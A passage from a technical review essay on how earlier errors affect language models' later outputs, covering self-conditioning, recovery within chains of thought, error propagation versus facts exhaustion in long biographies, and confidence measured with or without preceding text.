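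Larger models handled long histories better than smaller ones did, but not histories containing errors. With a correct history, models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100, but their accuracy dropped steadily as the researchers added errors. One possible reason is that larger models are better at picking up patterns from their context, including a series of wrong totals.

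With thinking turned on, Qwen3 models no longer showed the effect, and were about as accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is because reinforcement learning rewards correct results more than likely continuations, and because the conversation history leaves out the thinking from earlier turns, so the model works on each turn afresh. The models did not refer to their earlier answers in the thinking that the researchers read.

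Other remedies helped less. Gemma 3 models prompted to work step by step, without special training, still got worse as errors increased. Telling models to recheck the previous total gave mixed results. Removing older turns from the context improved accuracy, but that is possible only in tasks where those turns no longer matter.

Consistency with a wrong total cannot explain the results, and neither can treating that total as evidence, because an answer consistent with it counts as correct. Imitation of a careless author fits the results well, and Sinha and colleagues describe a drift towards "a personality that makes errors". Exposure bias could also contribute, since a long list of wrong sums is unlike most training text.

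The effect may well be weaker in factual answers, for two reasons. The prompt contains everything the model needs for the sum, so it could find an earlier slip by adding up again, but a model that writes "chemist" because it does not know the person's field cannot find that mistake by rereading its answer. A hundred repetitions of one operation also form a much clearer pattern than single claims about a birth, a prize and a death.

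The benefit of thinking may not carry over to long answers either. Qwen3 thought before each one-number reply, but a model writing a biography may think once, before the answer begins, and then write forty claims, each with all the earlier ones in its context. Thinking also can't supply a date the model never learned.

Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks by reading annotated failures of AI agents. They estimate that something similar happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based simulation). These estimates are loose because the researchers counted cases where an agent kept repeating a mistake, which may happen just because the original cause is still there.

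### Wrong answers earlier in a conversation

Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, ran a similar test on newer commercial models, using 43 geometry problems with numerical answers. In the altered conversations, the user asks the same question three times, and the model appears to have given the same wrong answer the first two times. That answer was the model's most common wrong answer in separate attempts, or a random number if the model always got the problem right.

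| Model | No wrong answers shown | Two wrong answers, shown as its own | One wrong answer suggested by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% | 16.6% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.9% | 38.1% | 41.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.6% | 79.3% | 68.6% |

The paper's main figure for the middle column is an average relative loss of 37% in accuracy, but the loss varied widely between models. GPT-4.1 lost almost two thirds of its accuracy and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about a sixteenth.

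In tests by Nam and colleagues, small open models mostly repeated an earlier mistake instead of making more mistakes of every kind. The tests used hard science questions with four options and inserted a randomly chosen wrong option as the model's earlier answer. If the insertion had no effect, about a third of the model's wrong answers would match it by chance. After two insertions, between 45% and 87% of wrong answers matched, depending on the model, and after ten, between 75% and 99%. This fits consistency or the evidence explanation better than imitation of a careless author. However, the test made repetition easy because the question was the same each time, whereas in a biography the next claim is about something else.

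The models' answers also became more uniform. Over 50 attempts per question, the entropy of Qwen3-4B's answers, a measure of how much they vary, fell from 0.78 bits to 0.15 after two wrong answers and 0.02 after ten. A confidence score based on agreement among those answers would have risen as accuracy fell.

Nam and colleagues conclude that initial confidence does little to protect a model. They measured how often a model solved each problem with and without the wrong answers, and calculated the rank correlation between the two rates. A correlation near 1 would mean that the problems a model solved most reliably without the wrong answers were also the ones it solved most reliably with them.

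The figures support the conclusion for only some models. With two wrong answers in context, the correlation was 0.13 for GPT-4.1 and between 0.23 and 0.47 for the seven small models. But it was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so for these two, initial reliability was a fairly good guide to which answers would stay correct. Accuracy also fell less on easy questions than on hard ones. After five wrong answers, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 97% to 95% on a set of school science questions, and from 41% to 15% on the hard questions. The evidence explanation predicts this pattern, but a correlation across 43 problems does not establish the cause.

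The test inserted wrong answers into the conversations as if the models had given them there. When a model always solved a problem, it might never have given the inserted number. The test therefore measures the effect of a mistake attributed to the model, which may differ from the effect of one the model has just made.

Training on conversations with planted mistakes made small models more resistant. On average, their accuracy with wrong answers in context was 43% higher (again in relative terms) than after ordinary reinforcement learning. The gain was much less consistent when the models faced wrong answers they had just written themselves. Nam and colleagues point out that a model in that position may also be unable to solve the question at all.

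### Errors within a chain of thought

Reasoning models can reconsider a mistake before they answer. Whether they do depends heavily on how far the mistake has already shaped the reasoning.

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, inserted faulty reasoning at the start of a model's thinking and let the model continue. They tested five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, all trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, on questions in mathematics, science and programming. Some of the inserted passages were complete but incorrect solutions written by a smaller model. Accuracy fell sharply in all five models.

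Adding an instruction to find and correct mistakes hardly changed the results. Ending the inserted passage with "But wait, let me think again" worked better, raising accuracy by 15 to 34 percentage points for wrong solutions and for solutions to a slightly altered question. Even so, the models reached at most about half their normal accuracy.

A model can write phrases such as "wait" without rechecking its first mistake. In another test, Yang and colleagues inserted the opening of a solution to an unrelated problem. They read 30 cases in which the 70-billion-parameter model then failed. In 29 of them, the model reconsidered at least once but only rechecked steps within the wrong problem.

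These results are much worse than Qwen3-32B's score on *Self-Correction Bench* with reasoning mode on. The models differ, and a complete wrong solution is a severe test because the model has to discard all of it. The wrong solution was also written by another model.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, studied mistakes that DeepSeek-R1 made itself. They asked it about internet standards, where answers can be checked against official documents. In one case, R1 had to name the standard that RFC 3866 replaced. RFC 3866 is about language tags in directories, but R1 gave it a title about email headers. Later in its reasoning, R1 claimed to quote an official web page with that false title, an author and a date, and wrongly concluded that RFC 3866 had not replaced any standard.

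On questions that R1 consistently got wrong, it introduced an average of 6.7 false claims in its reasoning. It kept 46% of them, corrected 42% and rejected 13%. In another set, the researchers added three false statements to each question. R1 kept 26% of these but 56% of the errors it introduced itself.

A model's own errors tend to be about things it does not know, while it may know enough to spot a planted one. This is a simpler explanation for the difference than a preference by R1 for its own mistakes. Lu and colleagues chose these chains because the answers were wrong, so the figures are higher than the rate at which R1 keeps its errors in general. Chains that led to correct answers contained, on average, fewer than one of R1's own errors.

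They then tried to correct the reasoning in 40 chains with false answers. They inserted a true statement before, at or after the first false claim and had a smaller model, trained on R1's output, continue from there. The model accepted about 72% of the corrections, but only 22.5% of the attempts led to a correct answer. Early corrections changed the later reasoning more than late ones. In one chain, the model accepted the correction and dropped a false claim that had followed from the mistake, but it then made other false claims and still got the answer wrong.

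## Whether errors build up over a long factual answer

Long answers tend to be less accurate than short ones, and there are three main explanations. Under error propagation, an earlier false claim raises the chance that later claims are false, whether or not the model would reject them in a new session. Under the long-context explanation, a model gets less accurate as the text in its context grows, even if all of that text is true. Under facts exhaustion, the model starts with the facts it can recall reliably and fills the remaining length with facts it recalls less reliably.

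The remedy for later errors depends on their cause. If earlier errors lead to later ones, correcting a wrong profession at the start of a biography would prevent some of the later errors. If the model is instead running out of facts, that correction would not prevent a wrong year of death, and a shorter answer would be safer.

### GPT-4o's biographies at five lengths

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) made the main attempt to separate the three explanations in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for biographies of 183 people in about 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words. An automatic checker split each biography into claims and compared them with Wikipedia, then searched Google for any claim that Wikipedia did not support. On a test set of 786 claims, the checker agreed with the majority of three human annotators 89% of the time.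 The 11% disagreement rate is larger than the error rates the checker measured, so comparisons between conditions are more reliable than the absolute figures.

Factual precision in biographies fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For 140 subjects other than people, such as viruses and supercomputers, it fell only from 98.1% to 96.9%. These are averages over whole answers. If the first 100 words of a 500-word biography are as accurate as a 100-word biography, and claims are evenly spread, precision in the other 400 words is about 89.5%.

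To look for error propagation, Zhao and colleagues first measured autocorrelation, which shows whether false claims tend to occur near each other. They wrote each answer as a series x₁, …, x_N, with 1 for a false claim and 0 for a true one. The autocorrelation between claims k places apart is

r_k = Σ (x_t − x̄)(x_{t+k} − x̄) / Σ (x_t − x̄)²

where x̄ is the answer's own share of false claims. The upper sum runs over all pairs of claims k places apart and the lower one over all claims. For neighbouring claims (lag 1), the average was about 0.1. At greater distances it was close to zero. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave about the same result for neighbouring claims, and Llama 3.1 8B gave 0.18.

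They then used a prompt to put a false detail into the first sentence of each biography, and had GPT-4o continue from both the original and the altered version. For example, they changed the date in "Harrison Ford is an American actor, born on July 13, 1942" to July 14, 1943.

| Factual precision | Original first sentence | Falsified first sentence |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 97.08% | 82.95% |
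| Second sentence | 92.01% | 91.50% |
| All sentences after the first | 90.79% | 91.17% |

The later text was no less accurate after a false opening, and the small rise in accuracy could easily be chance. About 60 claims followed each first sentence, so one extra false claim per biography would have lowered the accuracy in the last row by about 1.7 points. This is good evidence that mistakes of the kind planted here do not cause more errors later in the answer.

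To test the long-context explanation, they asked for a section on the person's early life or personal life, followed by 200 words on the person's career, and varied only the length of the opening section. When the opening was about early life, the precision of the career section was 92.50% after about 100 words and 92.26% after about 400. When it was about personal life, precision was 92.49% after about 150 words and 92.79% after 450. The test did not cover contexts of many thousands of words, but it did cover the lengths at which the biographies got worse. The similar precision is also some evidence against error propagation, because a longer opening section would normally contain more false claims.

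The remaining explanation was facts exhaustion. To test it, the researchers compared 400-word answers on one topic with answers that spent 200 words on each of two topics, combining the answers so that both conditions covered the same topics equally. Precision was 86.02% when early life and career were covered in separate answers and 88.27% when each answer covered both. Precision was higher in the two-topic answers for all three pairs of topics, by 2.25 to 2.86 points. Zhao and colleagues conclude that facts exhaustion is the main cause of the decline.

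The comparison fits that conclusion but does not rule out error propagation. Four hundred words on someone's early life contain more claims that bear on one another than 200 words on their early life and 200 on their career. Naming the wrong home town could lead a model to name the wrong school, and changing the topic would stop the error from spreading.

One of their examples also fits poorly. The 200-word biography of Nisar Ahmad Kakru, an Indian judge, falsely says he became chief justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court in 2009. But the 100-word and 500-word versions both give February 2010, so the model had not run out of knowledge about this. His earlier appointment to another court is a better example. Different versions put it in 1997, 1994 and 2000, which suggests the model was guessing.

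### A model with two error rates

An autocorrelation of 0.1 is hard to interpret without knowing how many extra errors it implies. A simple model gives an estimate. Suppose that a claim's chance of being false depends only on the claim just before it, and is *a* after a true claim and *b* after a false one. Without error propagation, *a* and *b* are equal. In the long run, a share *p* of claims is false, and each of these follows either a false claim or a true one:

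p = p × b + (1 − p) × a

Solving for *p* gives

p = a / (1 − b + a)

In this model the lag-1 autocorrelation is b − a, and at lag k it is (b − a) to the power k.

GPT-4o's long biographies had an error rate of about 9% and a lag-1 autocorrelation of about 0.1. These figures correspond to a chance of error of a = 0.081 after a true claim and b = 0.181 after a false one, so a false claim more than doubles the chance that the next one is false. But if every claim had the lower chance, the error rate would still be 8.1%. Each false claim leads to only about 0.11 further false claims on average (0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001 and so on).

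The model also predicts an autocorrelation of 0.01 at lag 2, which would look like zero, and the data showed the same. It cannot produce a steady decline over 500 words. The gap between the current error rate and the long-run rate shrinks tenfold with every claim, whatever the first claim's chance of being false, so the error rate levels off within a sentence or two.

A larger ratio between the two rates need not change much either. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, tested twelve models on tasks where every step has exactly one correct result, such as sorting a list by swapping neighbouring items. In the models' reasoning, 3.1% of steps were wrong after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one, a ratio of 2.87. The formula gives a long-run error rate of

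0.031 / (1 − 0.089 + 0.031) = 0.033

Without propagation, the error rate would be 0.031. Propagation nearly triples the risk at steps that follow an error, but there are few such steps, so it adds only about two errors per thousand steps.

Some of that ratio may not come from errors propagating. Difficult problems produce more errors at every step, and Guo and colleagues also estimate that the error rate rises as the reasoning gets longer. They make no prediction for open-ended text, so their figures illustrate the arithmetic but are not evidence about biographies.

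Errors would build up much more if each one had a lasting effect. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches a model in which every earlier error keeps raising the risk. If *q* is the chance of an error when all earlier steps are correct, and *c* measures the effect of earlier errors, the chance at step t is approximately

q × (1 + c)^(t − 1)

With q = 5% and c = 0.02, the fortieth claim would be false about 11% of the time. The paper presents this as an intuition and does not fit it to data. In Zhao and colleagues' biographies, autocorrelation was near zero beyond neighbouring claims, which is evidence against a strong effect of this kind. There is evidence that the effect can occur in other tasks, because accuracy in the running-total experiments on self-conditioning fell as the share of earlier errors rose.

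### The chance of an answer with no errors at all

A well-known argument holds that long answers are bound to fail. If each token has an independent chance *e* of being wrong, the chance that all *n* tokens are right is (1 − e)ⁿ, which approaches zero as *n* grows. With a 1% error rate, the chance that 100 tokens are all right is about 37%. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, attribute this form of the argument to a 2023 post by the AI researcher Yann LeCun.

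The formula gives the chance that an answer contains no errors, which differs from the share of its claims that are true. A biography of 40 claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being true, has a 13% chance of containing no errors. Its expected factual precision is 95%, and would be the same with 10 claims or 400. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) gives a 35% chance of no errors and an expected total of one error for ten items that are each 90% reliable.

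The argument does not depend on error propagation either. No claim in an error-free answer follows a false one, so the rate *b* does not affect the chance of an error-free answer. If the first claim also has an error rate of *a*, that chance is (1 − a)ⁿ. Guo and colleagues make the same point about their bound, which requires only the error rates after a correct history.

The error-free standard suits their tasks because one wrong swap usually spoils the final order of the list. With a 3.1% error rate per step, only 39% of 30-step attempts would be free of errors. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87.5% on problems that needed at most 10 swaps to 6.6% on those that needed more than 50. The standard suits biographies less well, because a biography with two false claims out of 40 still has 38 true ones.

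The formula is only approximate even for error-free answers. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) compared its predictions with the share of clinical trials for which a model satisfied all ten linked constraints when assessing the trial's quality. The formula predicted 89.35% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the observed share was 88.99%. It predicted 11.90% for Qwen3 32B and 2.17% for Llama 3.3 70B, but the observed shares were 8.80% and zero. One possible reason the observed shares were lower is that some constraints were harder than others, since unequal probabilities have a smaller product than equal ones with the same average.

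Arbuzov and colleagues object to the assumption that all tokens carry the same risk. They divide tokens into a small number *k* of key tokens, such as those that settle a fact, and a large number that grammar and the preceding text largely determine:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

If *k* grows more slowly than *n*, or stops growing, reliability falls much more slowly than in LeCun's version. Such slow growth in *k* seems plausible for an essay that develops a single idea, but less so for a biography, where each new fact brings another name or date that could be wrong. Arbuzov and colleagues note that nobody has measured *k* and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

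### Answers that are wrong from start to finish

Zhao and colleagues' autocorrelation compares each claim with the average for its own answer, so it can miss the worst case, in which one mistake makes nearly every claim false. Suppose the model confuses the scientist with another person of the same name, and 36 of 40 claims are false as a result. The answer's average error rate is then 0.9, and the autocorrelation measures only whether the four true claims are close together. If they are scattered, it will be near zero. If all 40 claims are false, the autocorrelation is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

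Pooling the claims from many answers avoids this problem but creates another, because topics differ in difficulty. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) asked models for several facts in one answer. Accuracy rose from a baseline of 30% to 57% after four correct facts in a row, and fell after a run of errors. The paper calls this pattern momentum and links it to snowballing.

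Differences between topics alone could produce that pattern. Suppose a model's accuracy varies from topic to topic around an average of 30%, following a beta distribution with parameters 1.9 and 4.5, and that no claim affects any other. Accuracy would then be 39% after one correct fact, 46% after two, 52% after three and 57% after four, because a run of correct facts would be a sign that the topic was easy.

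Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, shows how much this matters by calculating the two error rates both for all answers and for mixed answers only, which contain at least one true and one false claim. He had Qwen3 models write long answers to open-domain prompts with reasoning turned off, and a Claude model with web search labeled the claims.

| Model | All answers: a, b | b − a | Mixed answers: a, b | b − a |
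|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.74, 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.74, 0.80 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.44, 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.48, 0.68 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.33, 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.39, 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.23, 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.29, 0.50 | 0.21 |

Excluding answers that were entirely true or entirely false cut b − a by at least half. In the three larger models, the remaining difference is still about twice the autocorrelation in GPT-4o's biographies. For Qwen3-8B, the two-state formula gives a long-run error rate of 37% in mixed answers, compared with 29% if every claim had the lower of the two error rates. Propagation could therefore account for up to eight percentage points of the error rate.

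Even this may be partly an effect of difficulty, because answers with one false claim out of eight and answers with seven both count as mixed. There is also a bias in the other direction, because if exactly one claim in an answer is false, the claim after it must be true.

In mixed answers, the ratio of *b* to *a* rises from 1.08 to 1.71 with model size, and Chakrabarti concludes from this that errors snowball faster in bigger models. But the difference between *b* and *a* is almost the same for the three larger models. Among them, the ratio rises mostly because *a* falls, meaning that the larger models made errors less often after true claims.

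He also tried to establish a cause by changing the text between two consecutive false claims. In that text, he altered the model's token probabilities to reduce the variation in how much it disagreed with a larger reference model. The next claim was no longer false in 21% to 60% of cases, depending on the model and the strength of the change.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the experiment included only cases in which the second claim was false. Resampling the text would have made some of those claims true even without the intervention. In Qwen3-8B's mixed answers, half of the claims that follow a false one are true without any intervention, while the intervention made 33% to 39% of the second claims true. The experiment also left the first false claim in place, so it does not show whether that claim caused the second.

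Editing the earlier claims is a better test. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) did this in a DNA task whose items hardly depend on one another, so an edit does not change the correct answers to later items. The paper concludes that correctness in a long answer depends on the earlier part of the answer. In its unedited outputs, answers with no errors so far usually stayed correct, and those with mostly errors kept failing. An effect on items that do not depend on the edited ones would be closer to self-conditioning than to snowballing.

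### Changing a birth date and changing a profession

To plant mistakes in their experiment, Zhao and colleagues used a prompt that requested minor errors, such as wrong places, dates or career details, that would leave the main point of the sentence intact. In the invented biography of the scientist, an example would be changing her year of birth from 1901 to 1902. Her field, prize and year of death would stay the same, so the mistake would give the model little reason to get them wrong.

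Even falsifying a more consequential detail did not always affect what followed. The falsified opening of one biography placed Mike Trivisonno, a Cleveland radio host, in Cincinnati. In the next sentence, GPT-4o wrote that he was best known for a show on a Cleveland station, and it ended the biography by calling him one of Cleveland's most iconic radio personalities. It also left out his date of birth, which it had got wrong after the true opening. Omissions like this may help explain why precision did not fall.

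Other features of the test made it easier for the model to ignore the mistake. GPT-4o had instructions to include only accurate information, and the first sentence was part of the user's request, so the model had reason to treat it as someone else's text. The model also had fairly good information about most of these people, since about 91% of its later claims were true. A model's own mistakes are more likely to concern topics on which it lacks information, which may also be why DeepSeek-R1 kept more of its own false claims than of planted ones in Lu and colleagues' experiments.

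The experiment also tested only GPT-4o, which is now two years old. The autocorrelation result held for three models, so it has broader support, but autocorrelation measures whether errors are close together, not whether one depends on another. In the invented biography, claims 1, 3 and 4 are false and claims 2 and 5 are true. The lag-1 autocorrelation is −0.47, even though claims 3 and 4 both follow from claim 1. Conversely, splitting one false sentence into two claims can produce two neighbouring errors even if neither caused the other.

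Zhang and colleagues found a lot of snowballing, while Zhao and colleagues found little error propagation. This may be because the number of claims that depend on the first mistake differs. In the yes/no questions, the whole justification depends on the first word, whereas most claims in a biography do not depend on any particular earlier claim.

Averages can also hide serious harm to a few answers. Suppose one biography in ten gets the person's profession wrong, and this makes two of its 40 claims false. Those biographies lose five percentage points of factual precision, but the average over all biographies falls by only half a point. The two lines of research can therefore both be right, since mistakes about central facts may be rare but do a lot of damage to the answers that contain them.

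Researchers can look for such chains by tracing which claims support which. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) did this for AI agents that search the web and write reports, linking a later error to an earlier one when the earlier one supported or implied it. For Google's and OpenAI's agents, more than 57% of the errors at the start of these chains occurred in the first third of the work. The links show that later errors are consistent with earlier ones, but not that the agent would have avoided the later errors if it had not made the earlier ones.

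Nobody appears to have published an experiment that falsifies a person's profession or identity at the start of a biography and counts the errors that follow. The nearest experiment, in *From Architecture to Output* (2026), corrects an error instead. It takes responses in which the model answered a short factual question incorrectly, replaces the wrong answer with the correct one, and has the model continue from there. Two annotators then count the unsupported claims in the rest of each response. Even a large drop in later errors could come either from removing the mistake or from giving the model information it may not have had.

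A more direct test would take people whose field the model is unsure of, start their biographies with "She was a chemist" or "She was a physicist", and count errors separately for claims that depend on her field, like the chemistry prize, and claims that don't, like the dates. If errors snowball, the false opening should increase errors only in the claims that depend on her field. Under self-conditioning, it should increase errors in the dates as well. If facts exhaustion is the whole explanation, it should affect neither group.

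## Confidence given the preceding text and confidence in the claim alone

When a claim builds on an earlier one, its probability depends on whether the earlier one is true. For example, the claim that a scientist won a chemistry prize is plausible if she was a chemist and very unlikely if she was not, so any estimate of its probability has to assume something about her field. A reader who sees "80%" alone beside the claim can't tell what was assumed.

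### Four probabilities for one claim

Suppose the evidence leaves an even chance that she was a chemist. The probability that she won a chemistry prize in 1931 is 0.8 if she was a chemist and 0.02 if she was not.

While writing, the model computes the probability of the words given the preceding text. In a biography, it might give the exact sentence "She won a chemistry prize in 1931" a probability of only 0.001, because the text could continue in many other ways. This probability depends on the choice of topic and wording as well as uncertainty about the fact.

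The conditional probability is the chance that the claim is true given that the earlier claims are true. Here it is 0.8.

The unconditional probability is the chance that the claim is true whatever the status of the earlier ones. It averages over both possibilities for her field:

P(prize) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.41

The joint probability is the chance that the claim and all the earlier claims are true. To keep the sums short, leave out claims 2 and 4 (her year of birth and the polymers). For the prize, the joint probability is then

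P(chemist and prize) = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40

The table adds her year of death, which has a probability of 0.9 regardless of her field and prizes. Her field and the prize both come before it, so the joint probability of all three is 0.40 × 0.9 = 0.36.

| Probability | Prize | Year of death | What a reader learns about the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, given the preceding text | 0.001 | 0.002 | How likely the model was to write exactly this sentence next |
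| Conditional | 0.80 | 0.90 | If she was a chemist, she probably won it |
| Unconditional | 0.41 | 0.90 | She probably did not win it |
| Joint | 0.40 | 0.36 | Her field, the prize or both are probably wrong |

The unconditional and joint values for the prize are close because chemistry prizes almost always go to chemists. For the year of death, the joint value is much lower than the unconditional one because it also reflects doubt about her field and the prize, which are unrelated to the date.

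For an earlier claim A and a later claim B, the gap between the conditional and unconditional values is

P(B | A) − P(B) = P(not A) × [P(B | A) − P(B | not A)]

For the prize, the gap is 0.5 × 0.78 = 0.39. The gap is zero if A is certain or has no bearing on B, so in a biography the choice between the two confidences matters mainly for the few claims that could be snowballed errors.

The gap can also be negative. Suppose the model calls her a chemist and then writes that she taught physics for ten years. The second claim has a probability of 0.2 if she was a chemist and 0.9 if she was not. If the probability that she was a chemist is 0.5, the conditional value is 0.2 and the unconditional value is 0.55.

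Calibration tests usually reward the unconditional value, because checkers compare each claim with a source separately. Of 100 claims like the one about the prize, 41 would be true, so a score of 0.8 would look badly overconfident. The same score would be perfectly calibrated if the test counted only claims that follow a true earlier claim, since 80% of those would be true.

The scores that researchers measure are distinct from these probabilities. Stand-alone confidence, measured in a new session, is meant to estimate the unconditional value. In-context confidence matches the conditional value only if the model treats the preceding text as true. With the whole answer in context, a model could still report 0.41 if it treated the word "chemist" as uncertain.

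### The argument for leaving out the preceding text

The usual argument for measuring confidence in a claim alone is that the preceding text may be false and the model conditions on it as if it were true, so confidence measured with that text in context is supposedly too high.

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) built a method on this idea in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*. A model drafts an answer, writes questions to check it, answers them and revises the draft. In the "factored" version, the model answers each question in a separate prompt that does not contain the draft, so it cannot copy the draft's mistakes. In their example, a model lists Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York, but answers "Chicago" when asked separately where she was born. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) applies the same principle by training models on examples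 in which the answer to the check question does not depend on the first response.

Dhuliawala and colleagues report that about 17% of the names in Llama 65B's lists were correct, but the model answered about 70% of the separate questions correctly. This comparison exaggerates the harm done by the draft, because finding politicians born in a given city is harder than recalling where one politician was born. Two versions of their method, tested on biographies, give a fairer comparison. The average FActScore was 60.8% when the model answered the check questions with the draft in context and 63.7% when it answered them separately.

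The preceding text may contain errors, but most of it is usually correct, and correct text can help a model remember. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to name the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning off, it gave the wrong name. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then turned reasoning off again and put the facts from that list into the prompt, except the one that gave away the answer. The model was right again, but when the prompt contained meaningless filler of about the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

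Across two sets of 1,000 questions, related facts also helped more than filler did. Gekhman and colleagues call this effect factual priming. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) likewise argues that text a model writes before answering can help it recall a stored fact. This doesn't work for facts the model never learned. But if the model has stored the fact about the prize, a correct account of the scientist's early career might help it judge the claim, and checking the claim alone would remove that help.

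False facts in a model's reasoning appear to make its final answer less likely to be correct. On one of Gekhman and colleagues' question sets, 71.1% of final answers were correct when every fact in the reasoning was true, but only 32.2% when at least one was false. On the other set, the figures were 41.4% and 26.4%. Part of the difference exists because hard questions lead to both false facts and wrong answers.

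The researchers therefore also compared success rates on the same question with and without false facts in the reasoning. They plotted the rate with false facts against the rate without them and found slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, which they interpreted as a remaining harmful effect. However, they estimated some rates from as few as ten attempts, and random variation in the rates without false facts would also pull the slope below 1.

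The DNA task in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* provides more direct evidence, because the researchers edited the earlier items. Making correct items wrong hurt later accuracy more than correcting wrong ones helped it. If factual answers behave the same way, the harm from false context could outweigh the benefit of true context even when most of the text is true.

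A stand-alone check removes any helpful context in the preceding text, but letting the model reason before it gives its verdict can recover some of that help. The model can then recall related facts without reading the original answer, although it may repeat the same mistake.

Vazhentsev, Fadeeva and colleagues write in *Unconditional Truthfulness* (2024) that a model predicting its next token essentially treats everything generated so far as correct. In their example, Gemma 7B gives a low probability to "Spanish", the first word of a wrong answer, but high probabilities to all the words that follow. A score averaged over the words would hide most of the initial uncertainty.

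A language model conditions on the earlier words in its answer, but it doesn't have to treat them as true. Training text includes false statements followed by corrections, so a model can also learn to correct a false statement. According to Ortega and colleagues, a model treats its own words as if a human author had written them, which makes them strong evidence for a claim but not proof.

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested how much a model's final choice depends on seeing its first answer. They asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then let it change its choice. The second prompt either showed the first answer or replaced it with "xx".

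The model's average confidence in its first answer hardly changed when the prompt contained no new information and hid that answer. When the answer was visible, confidence rose by about 0.21 and the model never switched. GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their answers more often when those answers were visible.

An obvious mistake had a different effect. In another test, the model had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. The model abandoned the wrong answer in 74.5% of cases, compared with 8.8% when the prompt showed its real answer. It therefore does not always accept an answer presented as its own. But any model this size can tell an even number from an odd one, whereas a model that guessed "chemist" may have no knowledge to check the word against. The premise is probably closest to the truth where the model was initially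 unsure, which is also where a false claim is most likely.

In-context confidence can be too low rather than too high, even if the model believes everything it has written. The sentence about teaching physics, for example, would score too low because it fits badly with "chemist".

Text that contradicts a claim can also lower confidence too far. In some of Kumaran and colleagues' tests, the second prompt included advice that supposedly came from another model. When that advice contradicted a hidden first answer, Gemma's confidence in the answer fell about 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule would justify. A contradictory sentence earlier in the model's own answer might have a similar effect, although it differs from advice.

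Removing the preceding text does not guarantee a good estimate either. A model that wrongly treats the scientist as a chemist in every session will also be too confident about the prize in every session. The question can also reintroduce the mistake. "Did she win a chemistry prize in 1931?" suggests that she was a chemist, while "What prizes did she win?" does not. P(True) always includes such a hint, because the model has to read the claim in order to judge it. Dhuliawala and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with claims in yes/no questions whether they were true or false. On their harder list task, precision was 22% with open questions and 19% with yes/no questions.

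The argument therefore holds in a narrower form. In-context confidence is likely to be too high when a claim depends on a doubtful earlier claim and would be more plausible if the earlier one were true. For other claims, leaving out the preceding text helps little and may remove useful reminders.

### Claims that lose their meaning alone

Some claims cannot be checked without the surrounding text, such as "The film was directed by a Frenchwoman", which does not identify the film. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) therefore requires, as part of its definition of a claim, that a checker be able to judge it without the text before or after it.

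*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) proposes a looser test, in which missing context is a problem only if adding it would change the verdict on the claim. For example, a claim about an unnamed court decision passes if it could plausibly refer only to *Bush v. Gore*.

Claims that fail such tests need rewriting, which can bring back an earlier error. Suppose the scientist shares the name Anna Berg with a painter. To make claim 5 clear, a program writes "The chemist Anna Berg died in 1970." The date is right, but a strict checker will reject the claim because she was a physicist. The date alone had a probability of 0.9, but "chemist and died in 1970" has a probability of only 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45. Asking about the claim in a new session no longer leaves out the preceding text, because the claim now includes the most doubtful word of that text.

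In *Molecular Facts*, Gunjal and Durrett (2024) measured how often this could happen. They used two existing methods to rewrite 812 claims from long ChatGPT answers. One method turned "The album was released in 2018" into a sentence about "the 'Blackpink in Your Area' compilation album", which also asserts that the album is a compilation. They then had a model write articles that supported the original claim but not the added fact, and looked for claims that an automatic checker now rejected.

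After reading the rejected claims, the researchers judged that 1.7% of all claims contained unnecessary additions with the more cautious method and 9.6% with the other, or about one to four claims in a biography of 40. The added fact was deliberately left out of the articles, so these figures measure how many claims are vulnerable, and the rate of wrong verdicts in ordinary use could be lower.

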